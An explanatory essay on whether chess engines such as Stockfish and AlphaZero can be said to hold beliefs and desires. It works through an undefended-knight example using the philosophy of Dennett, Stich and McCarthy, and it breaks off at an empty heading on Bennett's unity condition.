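# Do game-playing programs have beliefs and desires, and what would open-world perception add?

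## What does a game-playing program take in, work out and put out?

A chess program, which players usually call an engine, takes in a position and returns a move. Such programs are about as old as computers. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol at the East Asian board game Go, a feat experts had expected to take at least another decade. Plaat (2026) tells the history of both programs in *Learning to Play*.

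Chess programs overtook human players long ago. According to the release notes for version 18 of Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and its top speed is more than 500 million positions a second. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), a log of test builds, dates version 19 to 5 September 2026. Stockfish's developers measured that version at up to 44 Elo points above the previous one (Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them). Nobody can accurately place the program on the human scale any more, because humans would need to get a few draws and wins against it. These claims are the developers' own, but they are hardly surprising after Deep Blue.

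People talk about game-playing programs the way they talk about each other, saying that a chess engine knows that taking the pawn loses, wants the open file or missed a fork. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the chess computer a leading example of a machine that people predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Whether it really has any depends at least partly on how it turns its input, which is smaller than one might guess, into its output.

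### The input

Most chess engines receive the game as lines of text from a second program, which displays the chessboard. They have no camera or board of their own. The *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) specifies the format of the text. One line gives the position. Another contains the word "go" and may include a limit on time or depth. The engine sends back reports on its progress as it calculates, and finally the word "bestmove", followed by the square a piece leaves and the square it moves to.

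Here is a position with Black (the lower-case letters) to move:

```
8   .  .  .  r  .  .  k  .
7   .  .  .  .  .  p  p  p
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  N  .  .  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  P  P  P
1   R  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

White has a king on g1, a rook on a1, a knight on d4 and three pawns. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8 and three pawns. Nothing defends the knight, and the black rook can capture it.

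An engine receives all this as one line: `3r2k1/5ppp/8/8/3N4/8/5PPP/R5K1 b - - 0 1`. The format is Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, and the *PGN-Standard*, a 1994 specification for exchanging chess data, defines its six fields. The first field describes the board row by row from the top, with a letter for each piece (capitals for White) and a digit for each run of empty squares. The next three give the side to move, the castling rights (a dash, since neither side has any) and the target square for en passant, a special pawn capture (another dash). The fifth counts the half-moves (turns by one player) since the last capture or pawn move, and the sixth gives the number of the current full move.

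That is almost everything that bears on the choice of a move. A player may claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, but, as ChessBase's *FEN Format* points out, the line does not contain enough information to settle such a claim. The interface therefore lets the sender add the moves that led to the position.

The line leaves out everything else a person at the board would be aware of, such as whether the pieces are ivory or plastic, what room they are in, and who is sitting opposite. It does not even indicate that anybody is playing a game. The same characters could come from a world championship, a newspaper puzzle or a programmer's test file, and the interface has a single command to announce new material of any of these kinds. An engine can receive some of the missing facts through optional settings for the opponent's name and rating, whether the opponent is a human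 or a computer, and whether the engine is playing or analysing. But the description of the position is complete without these settings, just as it is without the setting for how much memory the engine may use.

The engine also has no step for working out whether the description is right. A person has to work out what is on the board, and in bad light may take a bishop for a pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the programmers wrote the engine expecting the incoming line to be correct, and an illegal position could crash it. Version 19 checks more strictly, and if the position is illegal it prints an error message with the reason and then terminates. It still accepts a position that is legal but mistaken, such as one with a knight typed on d4 when it really stands on d5.

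### Search and evaluation

In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ such lines from the starting position. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

His substitute has two parts, and Deep Blue still had both. *Search* means working through possible moves and replies before choosing, down to some limited depth. An *evaluation function* then gives a score to each position where the search stops. Shannon offered one as an illustration, which in a shortened notation reads:

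f(position) = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 ΔW + 0.1 ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W for weak pawns (Shannon lists three kinds), and M for available legal moves. A king gets 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon described the two small weights as rough estimates.

To get from scores to a move, the program assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself. With White to move and a search of two half-moves, it takes each white move in turn, finds the black reply that leads to the lowest score, and then picks the white move for which that lowest score is highest:

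choose the move i that maximises minⱼ f(position after White's move i and Black's reply j).

A deeper search alternates between taking the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's, and passes the result back one step at a time. This procedure is called minimax.

Evaluation functions have changed a lot since Shannon's sum. In version 12, Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to replace a formula that people had built from chess concepts. An advantage of 1.0 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

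### The undefended knight

Suppose a simple program counts only material, using Shannon's piece values, and treats checkmate as worse than any loss of pieces. It follows every line to the same fixed depth. In the position above, White has 11 points of material and Black has 8, so Black would even the count by capturing the knight.

The capture is also a blunder, because it takes the black rook off the back row and lets the white rook give check on a8. Black's own pawns trap the king, so the only legal reply is to move the rook back to d8, where White captures it and gives mate (1...Rxd4 2.Ra8+ Rd8 3.Rxd8 mate).

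| Half-moves searched | Critical line after the capture, as far as the search goes | Count, White to Black | Best that Black can get without the capture | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1...Rxd4 | 8 to 8 | 3 behind | the capture |
| 3 | 1...Rxd4 2.Ra8+ Rd8 | 8 to 8 | 3 behind | the capture |
| 4 | 1...Rxd4 2.Ra8+ Rd8 3.Rxd8 mate | 8 to 3, and mate | 3 behind | something else |

A search of three half-moves ends with Black's rook returning to d8. White has won nothing back by then, so the material count is level, which is better for Black than being three points behind. One half-move later, the line ends in mate. Black also ends up five points behind, so the capture would now score worse even on material alone. A quiet move such as 1...g6 keeps the deficit at three points and gives the king an escape square on g7.

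The two programs have the same instructions and piece values, and they received the same line of text. They differ only in one number, the depth limit, but a spectator would say that the second program knows about the mate and the first doesn't.

Shannon saw that a count of material is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, so he proposed that the search should continue until the position settles down instead of stopping at a fixed depth. His rough test counts a position as unsettled if, among other things, more pieces attack a piece than defend it. After 2...Rd8 one white rook attacks the black rook and nothing defends it, so a program with this test would look one half-move further and find the mate. Modern engines search deeper along forcing lines, for instance after checks, and cut most other lines short. According to its FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 at a nominal depth of 50 considered on average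 about one and a half of the 20 to 40 moves available at each half-move, and as a result it misses some short mates that a plain search would find. The plain program in the table is a simplification, useful because readers can check everything it does by hand.

### Learning by self-play

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learns almost entirely from its mistakes. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

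The central part of AlphaZero is a neural network that takes a position s and produces a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a single number v that estimates how the game will end. A network that turns a position into move probabilities is called a *policy network*. AlphaZero's network does this and also evaluates the position.

Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. Before each move the program runs 800 simulated continuations. Each simulation goes down the tree of possible moves and favours moves that it has tried seldom so far, that have a high probability in p, and that have led to good values. The program then plays moves in proportion to how often the simulations visited them. At the end of the game the rules supply a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. This is the program's *reward*, the number that training pushes it to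 increase. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second pulls the probabilities p towards π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves. The third keeps the parameters small. The loop can improve play because the search and network together generally choose better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to imitate these slightly better moves, and the next search uses the improved network.

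For chess this took 44 million games and nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, won 28 and drew the rest, while searching about 80 thousand positions a second to its opponent's 70 million. (The result is a snapshot. The developers of Stockfish put version 11 at 150 Elo points above the version that lost.)

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, but no piece values or human games to copy. The program uses the rules to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. Earlier programs had learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, whereas AlphaZero receives its pieces already sorted by type and square, as a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight. Its output covers 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero. The algorithm is general,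 but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The chess network is a *narrow program* in the sense that it can only play chess.

In the undefended-knight position, a program of this type has a learned probability for the capture, a learned value for the position, and the results of its simulations. It has no material count that could mislead it.

### Belief, desire and aboutness

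The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says that philosophers usually use "belief" to mean, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case. People can believe something without thinking about it, as most people believe at this moment that they have heads. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, from desires, which are satisfied if the world comes to be the way the desirer wants it.

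For machines, it helps to define beliefs and desires by what they do. A *belief* is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly, and a *desire* is a state that sets what the system acts to bring about. Neither definition requires consciousness or language, which some philosophers would count as a defect.

Beliefs and desires are also about things. The belief that the knight on d4 is undefended is about that knight and represents it as undefended. Together, these make up the belief's *content*. Being about something is called *intentionality*, an unfortunate term because it has no special connection with doing things on purpose.

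Candidates for beliefs and desires are easy to find in a chess program. Shannon proposed to store the board as 64 numbers, each between −6 and +6. A white knight on d4 would be a 2 in the entry for that square. That number changes when the knight moves, and it affects which move the program chooses. If it is a belief, then the line of text with the mistyped knight produces a false one. The candidate for a desire is the rule that picks the move with the highest score or, in AlphaZero's case, the training towards +1. But a thermostat also has a state that varies with the temperature and affects what the heating does, so finding these candidates does little to show that the program has beliefs or desires.

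### Closed domains and open worlds

Shannon chose chess partly because its rules define exactly which moves a player may make and what counts as winning. Chess is a *closed domain*, a setting whose objects, states and permitted actions are all specified before play begins. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and a game has three possible results.

The set of possible chess positions is large but closed. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ of them, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction. But every position is an arrangement of the same few kinds of pieces on the same 64 squares, and the notation could already describe it before anyone reached it.

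An *open world* is a setting that can include objects, events and changes no designer listed. The same game played on a café table takes place in an open world. A bottle cap may stand in for a lost pawn, a child may pocket the rook, or the opponent may leave to take a phone call and not come back. FEN has no character for a bottle cap, and the interface has no command for reporting that a child has taken the rook. A human player deals with these things and carries on with the game, using what they know about bottle caps and children.

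The position the engine receives also stays the same while it calculates. Time matters because the players have clocks, but the engine receives it as another item of text that gives the milliseconds left for White and for Black.

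## When does Dennett count a system as a believer, and does a chess program qualify?

Suppose a spectator wants to predict whether a chess program playing Black will take an undefended knight. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of making such a prediction, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the spectator predicts the move using the machine's physical make-up and the laws of nature. This would mean tracing the electrical activity in the processor from the input of the position to the output of a move. Dennett thought this possible in principle but hopeless in practice. People do take the physical stance towards computers, but mostly when something has broken. Someone who knows no chess can still predict from this stance that an unplugged machine won't move the knight.

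From the *design stance*, the spectator predicts what the system will do by assuming that its parts will work as designed. For a plain program that counts material, this means working through its instructions by hand. They lead to the capture if the search limit is three half-moves, but to another move if it is four. The spectator can work at various levels of detail, from search and evaluation down to single switches, without needing to know what the switches are made of.

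From the *intentional stance*, the spectator treats the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The spectator assumes that Black wants to avoid mate and win material, and knows the rules and where the pieces stand. The capture allows mate on the back row, so the spectator predicts that a rational Black will play something else. A chess player can work this out in a few seconds without knowing anything about the program. The prediction is correct for the program that searches four half-moves but not for the one that searches three.

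Dennett expected failures of this kind. The design stance assumes that nothing is broken, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. The program that takes the knight isn't broken, but its depth limit is too low for this position. The spectator can explain the mistake afterwards by saying that the program didn't know about the mate. But to predict the next such mistake, the spectator has to find out the depth limit or watch the program make similar mistakes, and is by then relying heavily on the design stance.

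According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent who wanted to beat one did best to use the intentional stance, which meant working out the machine's strongest move and assuming it would play it.

### From "as if" to "in the fullest sense"

Anyone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer already treats it as having information and goals, and Dennett said it was a small step to call these beliefs and desires. Having information in his sense requires being able to use it. In his example, a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses its information in one sense, but can't use it. A chess computer's information about the positions of the pieces has to affect its choice of move, and having information in this way is already close to believing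 something about them.

In 1971 Dennett defined an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition leaves open whether the system really has any. He didn't mind if readers preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", since the predictions would be the same. He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person could reasonably take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. He did not offer the computer as a model of a mind, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it is a machine for playing chess, which no human or animal is.

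Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy has to predict the behaviour "reliably and voluminously", so a few lucky guesses are not enough.

Dennett also gave rules for applying the intentional stance. The predictor assumes that the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience, and then that it has the desires it ought to have given its situation. The predictor then expects the system to act rationally on both. One of Dennett's examples fits the position with the undefended knight. He wrote that the chess computer won't take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would lose its rook, and it does not want that to happen.

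The two papers differ because Dennett's account of belief changed, not because of anything about chess computers. A reader could accept everything he wrote in 1971 and still suppose that real belief involves something further, which the computer lacks. In the 1981 account, to believe something just is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. On this view, once someone agrees that the interpretation works, there is no further question of whether the program *really* believes that the capture loses.

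Dennett's standard makes believers rather common. He accepted that even a simple thermostat has a minimal version of the beliefs people have, and that the difference is one of degree, though a very large one.

### The lectern and the Martians

If a thermostat counts as a believer, it is not obvious what doesn't. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with these attitudes would stay where it is, which is what the lectern does.

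Dennett answers that the prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same test excludes some chess programs, such as one that picks legal moves at random. After each move, a spectator could say that the program wanted to reach exactly that position, but this description would fit every possible game and so would never predict anything. The claim that a program wants to avoid mate and can see the check on a8 does make a prediction, because it rules out the capture before the program has moved.

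The opposite worry is that the intentional stance is only a shortcut for people who can't calculate what a system will do from how it works. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and someone with enough calculating power could do the same for a chess computer or a person. A thing could then be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one, which would be odd. Dennett conceded that he had sometimes presented his view in a way that invited this reading, which he wanted to discourage.

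Dennett used a thought experiment that he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Imagine Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, having calculated in advance every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have reacted in the same way. Dennett argued that Martians who see only particles would miss what these cases have in common.

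He added a prediction contest. A woman answers the telephone, and a human observer hears her side of the call: her husband is coming home within the hour, he is bringing his boss to dinner, and he should pick up some wine. The observer predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after working out every turn and every near-collision on the way, and to him the human's success looks like magic. (As Dennett noticed, there is a flaw in the story. A Martian who enters a contest is already treating his opponent as someone with beliefs and a wish to win.)

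A spectator who owns a second copy of a plain chess program is in much the same position as the Martians. The spectator can predict every move exactly by running the copy, without thinking about rooks or kings. But running it doesn't show that a strong human player would also decline the knight, or that a well-trained network with no material count very probably would too. One run also doesn't show that all three would decline if the white rook stood on b1 instead of a1, and that all three would capture if Black's pawn stood on h6 and left the king a way out. The three players share no code and have little in common physically, but the same description of what Black knows and wants applies to all of them.

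Dennett therefore argued that although anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance toward a system, how well it would work if someone adopted it is an objective fact about the system. The charge of observer-dependence rests on confusing that choice with that fact.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by taking an object apart but which are useful in physics. He contrasted these with "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is well defined but useless. Most philosophers assumed that beliefs either exist, like viruses, or don't, like banshees. Dennett called his own position mild realism and placed it between the view that beliefs are structures in the brain and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation.

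Dennett's argument uses pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots that form a row of black bars with some random errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, it is shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

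How much shorter depends on the errors. If noise flips each dot with probability *q*, the best code needs on average about

900 × [−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)] bits,

plus a few to describe the bars. With a quarter of the dots flipped this comes to roughly 730, so there is still a pattern although the picture looks messy. With half of them flipped it comes to 900, and nothing remains of the bars.

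The same arithmetic works for chess. In 1981 Dennett guessed that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them. Take 35 as the number of legal moves, which is an assumption but a reasonable one for the middle of a game. If the intentional stance narrows the field to six equally likely moves, the gain is

log₂ 35 − log₂ 6 = log₂(35/6) ≈ 2.5 bits per move.

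The intentional stance supplies about 2.5 bits per move, roughly half the 5.1 bits needed to single out one move of 35. In 1991 Dennett put its power slightly higher, writing that it can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would be 3.3 bits. His "only" is fair, because at 2.5 bits a move, a predictor following one side through 40 moves rules out all but one in about 10³⁰ of the possible sequences and is still left with about 10³¹.

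This assumes that the program always plays one of the six moves. If it plays a different move one time in five, the gain drops to about 1.4 bits. For a program that moves at random, the gain is zero.

A gain of 1.4 bits a move saves about 55 bits over a 40-move game. The full description is still not shorter, because it must also specify how to recognise a sensible move, which would take far more than 55 bits. But that specification is needed only once, so over thousands of games the total savings exceed its length, and the pattern then counts as real by Dennett's 1991 test. The program's own code is also a short description of the same games, and an exact one, but Dennett had already allowed that one pattern in a system's behaviour doesn't exclude another.

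In the position with the undefended knight, Black has 17 legal moves. Five of them let White force mate on the back row: taking the knight, three other rook moves down the file, and the rook's move to a8. A predictor who rules out these five gains only log₂(17/12), or about half a bit. Still, a spectator who only counted pieces would have expected Black to take the knight.

It remains unclear how realist Dennett's view is. He described patterns as by definition candidates for recognition, which ties them to some possible observer, but in the same paper he called them real even if nobody can find the description that captures them. Millhouse (2021) also finds the degree of realism unclear, and proposes a stricter test based on the physical system itself. On this test, a pattern is well instantiated if a short program could compute the interpretation under which the system has that pattern.

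### Predicting a stronger player

Only someone who can tell which moves are sensible can narrow 35 moves to six. Dennett noted in 1971 that a prediction may fail simply because the predictor is worse than the computer at finding the best move. Today, anyone's predictions of a strong engine's moves can fail for this reason.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he can't predict Kasparov's moves. He can only look for the best move with his own modest knowledge of chess, and he would guess the same move if the player were "Mr. G", a grandmaster not in the running for world champion. His belief that Kasparov is the better player instead lets him predict that Kasparov will win, though not how.

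In the discussion under *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins behave like this too. Nobody can predict a single toss, but over many tosses about half will come up heads, and presumably the coin isn't intelligent. Readers of the original post wondered about gravity, since a ball might be said to "want" to minimise its potential energy.

As with the lectern, attributing desires to the coin or the ball seems to add nothing to the predictions. Most long sequences of tosses contain about as many heads as tails, so counting is enough to predict the coins, and physics is enough to predict where the ball goes. Counting doesn't predict that Kasparov will win, however, because neither player would be the favourite if both picked legal moves at random. That prediction depends on what Kasparov is trying to do and how good he is at it.

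This kind of prediction is very reliable but gives little information. A game has three possible results, so predicting the right one provides at most 1.6 bits, while a predictor who could narrow every move to six options would gain about 100 bits over a game. A weak player can also predict that the engine won't give up its queen for nothing and will punish a blunder, but it is debatable whether all this prediction together is voluminous enough for Dennett's 1981 definition.

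If having beliefs depended on who was watching, an engine would lose its beliefs once it played too well for its observer to predict, which can't be right. Dennett's 1991 wording avoids this, because the pattern is there even if no human can describe it. But the predictor then becomes imaginary. To recognise all of Stockfish's best moves as the best, a predictor would have to analyse about as well as Stockfish does, and the intentional stance was attractive because it saved people that work.

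AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shows the uses and limits of the intentional stance for a very strong human player. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that Lee could not predict the program's moves from how it worked, so he had to ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do. One move still surprised him because it looked irrational to him. Bridewell assumes that nothing inside AlphaGo is built like a belief or a desire, but says this doesn't affect whether people can use the stance.

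Bridewell says that people afterwards used words such as "discover" and "understand" to describe the move. He thinks that the usual loose use of these words hides the fact that nobody has explained the move. It also leaves readers to guess how far the comparison with a person goes. If a spectator says that AlphaGo played somewhere because it believed the point was valuable, this adds little to saying that it played there, unless the spectator could also have predicted what else it would do if it believed that.

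### Does the account demand too much rationality?

The intentional stance starts from what a system ought to believe, but most systems don't believe everything they ought to. This is the philosopher Stephen Stich's main complaint in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), a reprint of a 1981 paper. He argues that an ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. People forget things and get their sums wrong, and we allow for that when we talk about their beliefs. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands back two cents too little, his customer assumes that he isn't very good at arithmetic yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

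Stich saw two ways for Dennett to respond. On the "hard line", a system can't be described in terms of beliefs when it isn't rational, and the predictor has to move to the design stance. Stich thought this was plainly false in the lemonade stand example. On the "soft line", there can be imperfect intentional systems with stated limits on their memory or reasoning. Stich preferred this line, but didn't see why perfect rationality should then have any special place. In his view, people measure others against themselves. They have no difficulty with mistakes they might make, and are at a loss only when someone's reasoning is too unlike their own.

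Chess makes the problem with the ideal especially clear. The rules and the position entail that the capture loses, so a program that knew both and believed everything that followed from its beliefs would know about the mate whatever its depth limit. It would also know the result of perfect play from the starting position, since that follows from the rules too. No program comes close, because there are far too many lines of play to search.

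Dennett replied in 1981 that a predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality, then revises downwards as evidence comes in, and considers only the conclusions that matter to what the system does next. He also held that a person is sometimes so muddled that there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, and that this is itself an objective fact. In another 1981 paper, which Stich quotes, Dennett granted that people constantly correct their predictions using what they have learned about one another, but insisted that these corrections build on a framework about what it is rational to believe.

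Dennett had earlier been reluctant to build a fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief. He compared such an allowance to a chess rule that counts any game with no more than *k* illegal moves as legal. If weak players overlook an average of three illegal moves a game, they are still playing chess, but they are breaking its rules.

The soft line works very well for the plain chess program. The description "It wants material, dreads mate and sees three half-moves ahead" predicts both its mistaken capture of the knight and its other blunders. Dennett had asked what could justify stopping at one set of inferences rather than another, and here the depth limit does. But this is hardly a purely intentional description, because the three-half-move limit is a feature of the program's design, even if a patient opponent could discover it by setting traps.

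Stich also challenged Dennett's reason for expecting animals to be rational, which was natural selection. He argued that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and may live longer for it. Similarly, developers of chess engines keep whatever wins more games, even when a shortcut makes the program miss mates in some positions, as it does in Stockfish.

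Stich also raised an objection about a system's internal workings. He read Dennett as treating beliefs as conveniences for calculation that need not correspond to anything in the head. Yet Dennett had written in 1980 that discovering some people were puppets controlled remotely by Martians could conceivably undermine their standing as believers. Stich pointed out that the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before. If that discovery would matter, then there must be more to belief than predictable behaviour.

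The chess counterpart would be a program that passes the position to a hidden grandmaster and plays the move she chooses. It would decline the knight as reliably as any engine. Most people would say that the grandmaster knows about the mate and the program doesn't. Dennett's appeal to real patterns doesn't settle the matter, because the moves form the same pattern whether an engine or a grandmaster chooses them. A defender of Dennett can count the grandmaster as part of the system, but we can't tell from the moves alone where the system's boundary lies.

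### The verdict on a chess program

Dennett's 1971 account classifies a chess program as an intentional system and goes no further, but his 1981 account also counts it as a believer. This applies to Stockfish, AlphaZero and both plain programs, including the one that blunders. A spectator who knows that program's weakness can say it believed the capture was safe. Dennett had already allowed for chess computers that play imperfectly, and for a mouse tricked into a stupid belief. He also thought that people hedge their ascriptions of belief more when the behaviour is less adaptable. For example, they put "believes" in quotation marks when they say that a duckling "believes" the first moving thing it sees is its mother.

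We use the intentional stance to predict only the program's chess moves, so the beliefs and desires that help with prediction are about pieces, threats and results. The program can therefore be a believer "in the fullest sense" without believing very much, and the remark about a pinched and artificial rationality is consistent with the 1981 claim.

By Dennett's standards, being able to explain every step of a chess program without mentioning beliefs is no reason to deny that it has any. He thought a good explanation should do this. Anyone who describes a part of a system as reading a message or giving an order takes out what he called a loan of intelligence, and has to repay it by showing how simpler parts do the job. The loan is fully repaid for the plain chess program, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out the search and the count of material. On his view, this explains how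 the program acts on what it knows.

Dennett wrote that successfully predicting a system's behavior from its beliefs and desires neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of its design. On this account, two programs that always chose the same moves would have the same beliefs about chess, even if one used search and the other used a different method.

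## What tests for machine belief have been proposed, and does a game program pass them?

Dennett's account settles whether a system counts as a believer at all, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular machine, in its present state, believes that there is a knight on d4. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy shared most of Dennett's reasons for describing machines in mental terms and set out criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines.

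### McCarthy's belief predicate

McCarthy considered it *legitimate* to describe a machine as having beliefs if the description gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the description *useful* if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. A description can be legitimate but useless, and McCarthy doubted that such a description is ever logically required, even for people.

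McCarthy argued that mental terms are useful even to someone who has the complete program and can run it, because the program text doesn't show the program's current state and a simulation may be a billion times too slow. Like Dennett's Martians, someone who only runs the program would also miss general facts about its behaviour. Programmers can often fix a fault by asking which false belief the program has, and then reading only enough of the code to find out where that belief came from.

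McCarthy formalized machine belief with a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a chess program, s might include the 64 stored numbers that describe the board, and p might be "There is a white knight on d4". The observer chooses the language of these sentences, and the machine need not contain anything like a sentence.

Anyone who knows how a machine works can write a predicate that ascribes beliefs to it. McCarthy thought nobody could write a single predicate that works for every machine in every environment. His general definition of belief, β(W, M, B), therefore tests whether a predicate B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. A good account ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true.

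The test judges a whole set of beliefs at once. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram, where the solver guesses a cipher and accepts it if it turns the entire text into a plausible message. The solver doesn't prove the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. McCarthy expected that two different good belief predicates would almost never turn up for a machine either. If several do, the machine believes only what all of them attribute to it.

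### The thermostat and the chess program

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

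The chess program considered here is a simple one that counts material and searches four half-moves ahead. A modest predicate ascribes to it beliefs about what stands on each square and about the material count, or mate, that each of its moves leads to. It also ascribes to the program the goal of avoiding mate and getting the best count. The table applies McCarthy's seven criteria to the chess program and the thermostat. The verdicts on the thermostat largely follow McCarthy's own.

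| Criterion | Thermostat | Plain chess program |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another | No application, since it does no reasoning | Met only within the search depth |
| 2.2 They change reasonably, for instance through observation or messages, and not too fast | Met | Met for the position it receives |
| 2.3 They are as consistent as possible | Met | Met |
| 2.4 The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | Met | Met |
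| 2.5 It believes what it asserts, and its messages further its goals | No application, since it sends only commands | First half met, second half failed |
| 2.6 It has beliefs about its own beliefs, where we want to ascribe them | No application | No application |
| 2.7 No smaller set of beliefs would account for as much | Met | Met by the modest set, failed by richer ones |

The first criterion is hardest to meet for the program that searches only three half-moves and therefore takes the undefended knight. Its search stops one half-move before the mate, so it has no belief about the mate, which is about as obvious as anything in chess. If the mate is obvious only to a system that looks one half-move further, as a defender could argue, the criterion excludes very little. McCarthy put "obvious" in quotation marks and gave no measure of it. The blunder does satisfy criterion 2.4, because the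 program makes the move it believes will even the count.

Criterion 2.2 has to be applied carefully if the program tries out moves on its only stored board. The 64 numbers then change thousands of times a second during a search, and it would be silly to say that the program's belief about where the knight is changes with them. A sensible predicate bases the beliefs on the position the program received, not on the positions it tries during the search.

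An engine that reports its scores while it calculates makes something like assertions, and these match the numbers that determine its move. But McCarthy also wanted a machine's communications to further its goals, and reporting the score does not help Black avoid mate. The program sends the reports because its programmers followed the interface.

A spectator may say that the program knows its back row is weak and wants to give its king an escape square. The modest predicate explains the same moves without beliefs about weak back rows, so the economy criterion (2.7) favours it. But McCarthy also preferred predicates that fit a whole family of machines. "Taking the knight loses" can apply to AlphaZero too, whereas a belief about the material count can't. McCarthy made a similar point about thermostats, whose beliefs vary less between models than their ways of measuring temperature do.

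McCarthy's cryptogram analogy suggests a worry that different sets of beliefs and desires could fit the same behavior. For example, we would predict the same moves if we said that Black wants to be mated and believes every move leads to the opposite of what it really leads to. The first two criteria count heavily against this reading, because such beliefs neither follow from the position nor come from the input. The thermostat is a more doubtful case, somewhat like a cryptogram too short to have a single clear solution. McCarthy offered a second reading of it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and couldn't say which reading was better.

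So the plain program does fairly well on usefulness and on most of the criteria, but legitimacy is harder to judge. If we hear that a person believes the capture loses, we expect her to decline it, to say why if asked, and perhaps to warn a friend who is about to make the same capture. Only the first of these expectations carries over to the program, and McCarthy didn't say how much must carry over for the ascription to be legitimate.

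*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for belief in language models. Coherence and use resemble McCarthy's criteria, but accuracy does not, because he judged a predicate without asking whether the beliefs it ascribed were true. Uniformity requires a system to represent truth the same way across subjects, which is hard to test on a program that deals with only one subject.

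### Bennett's unity condition

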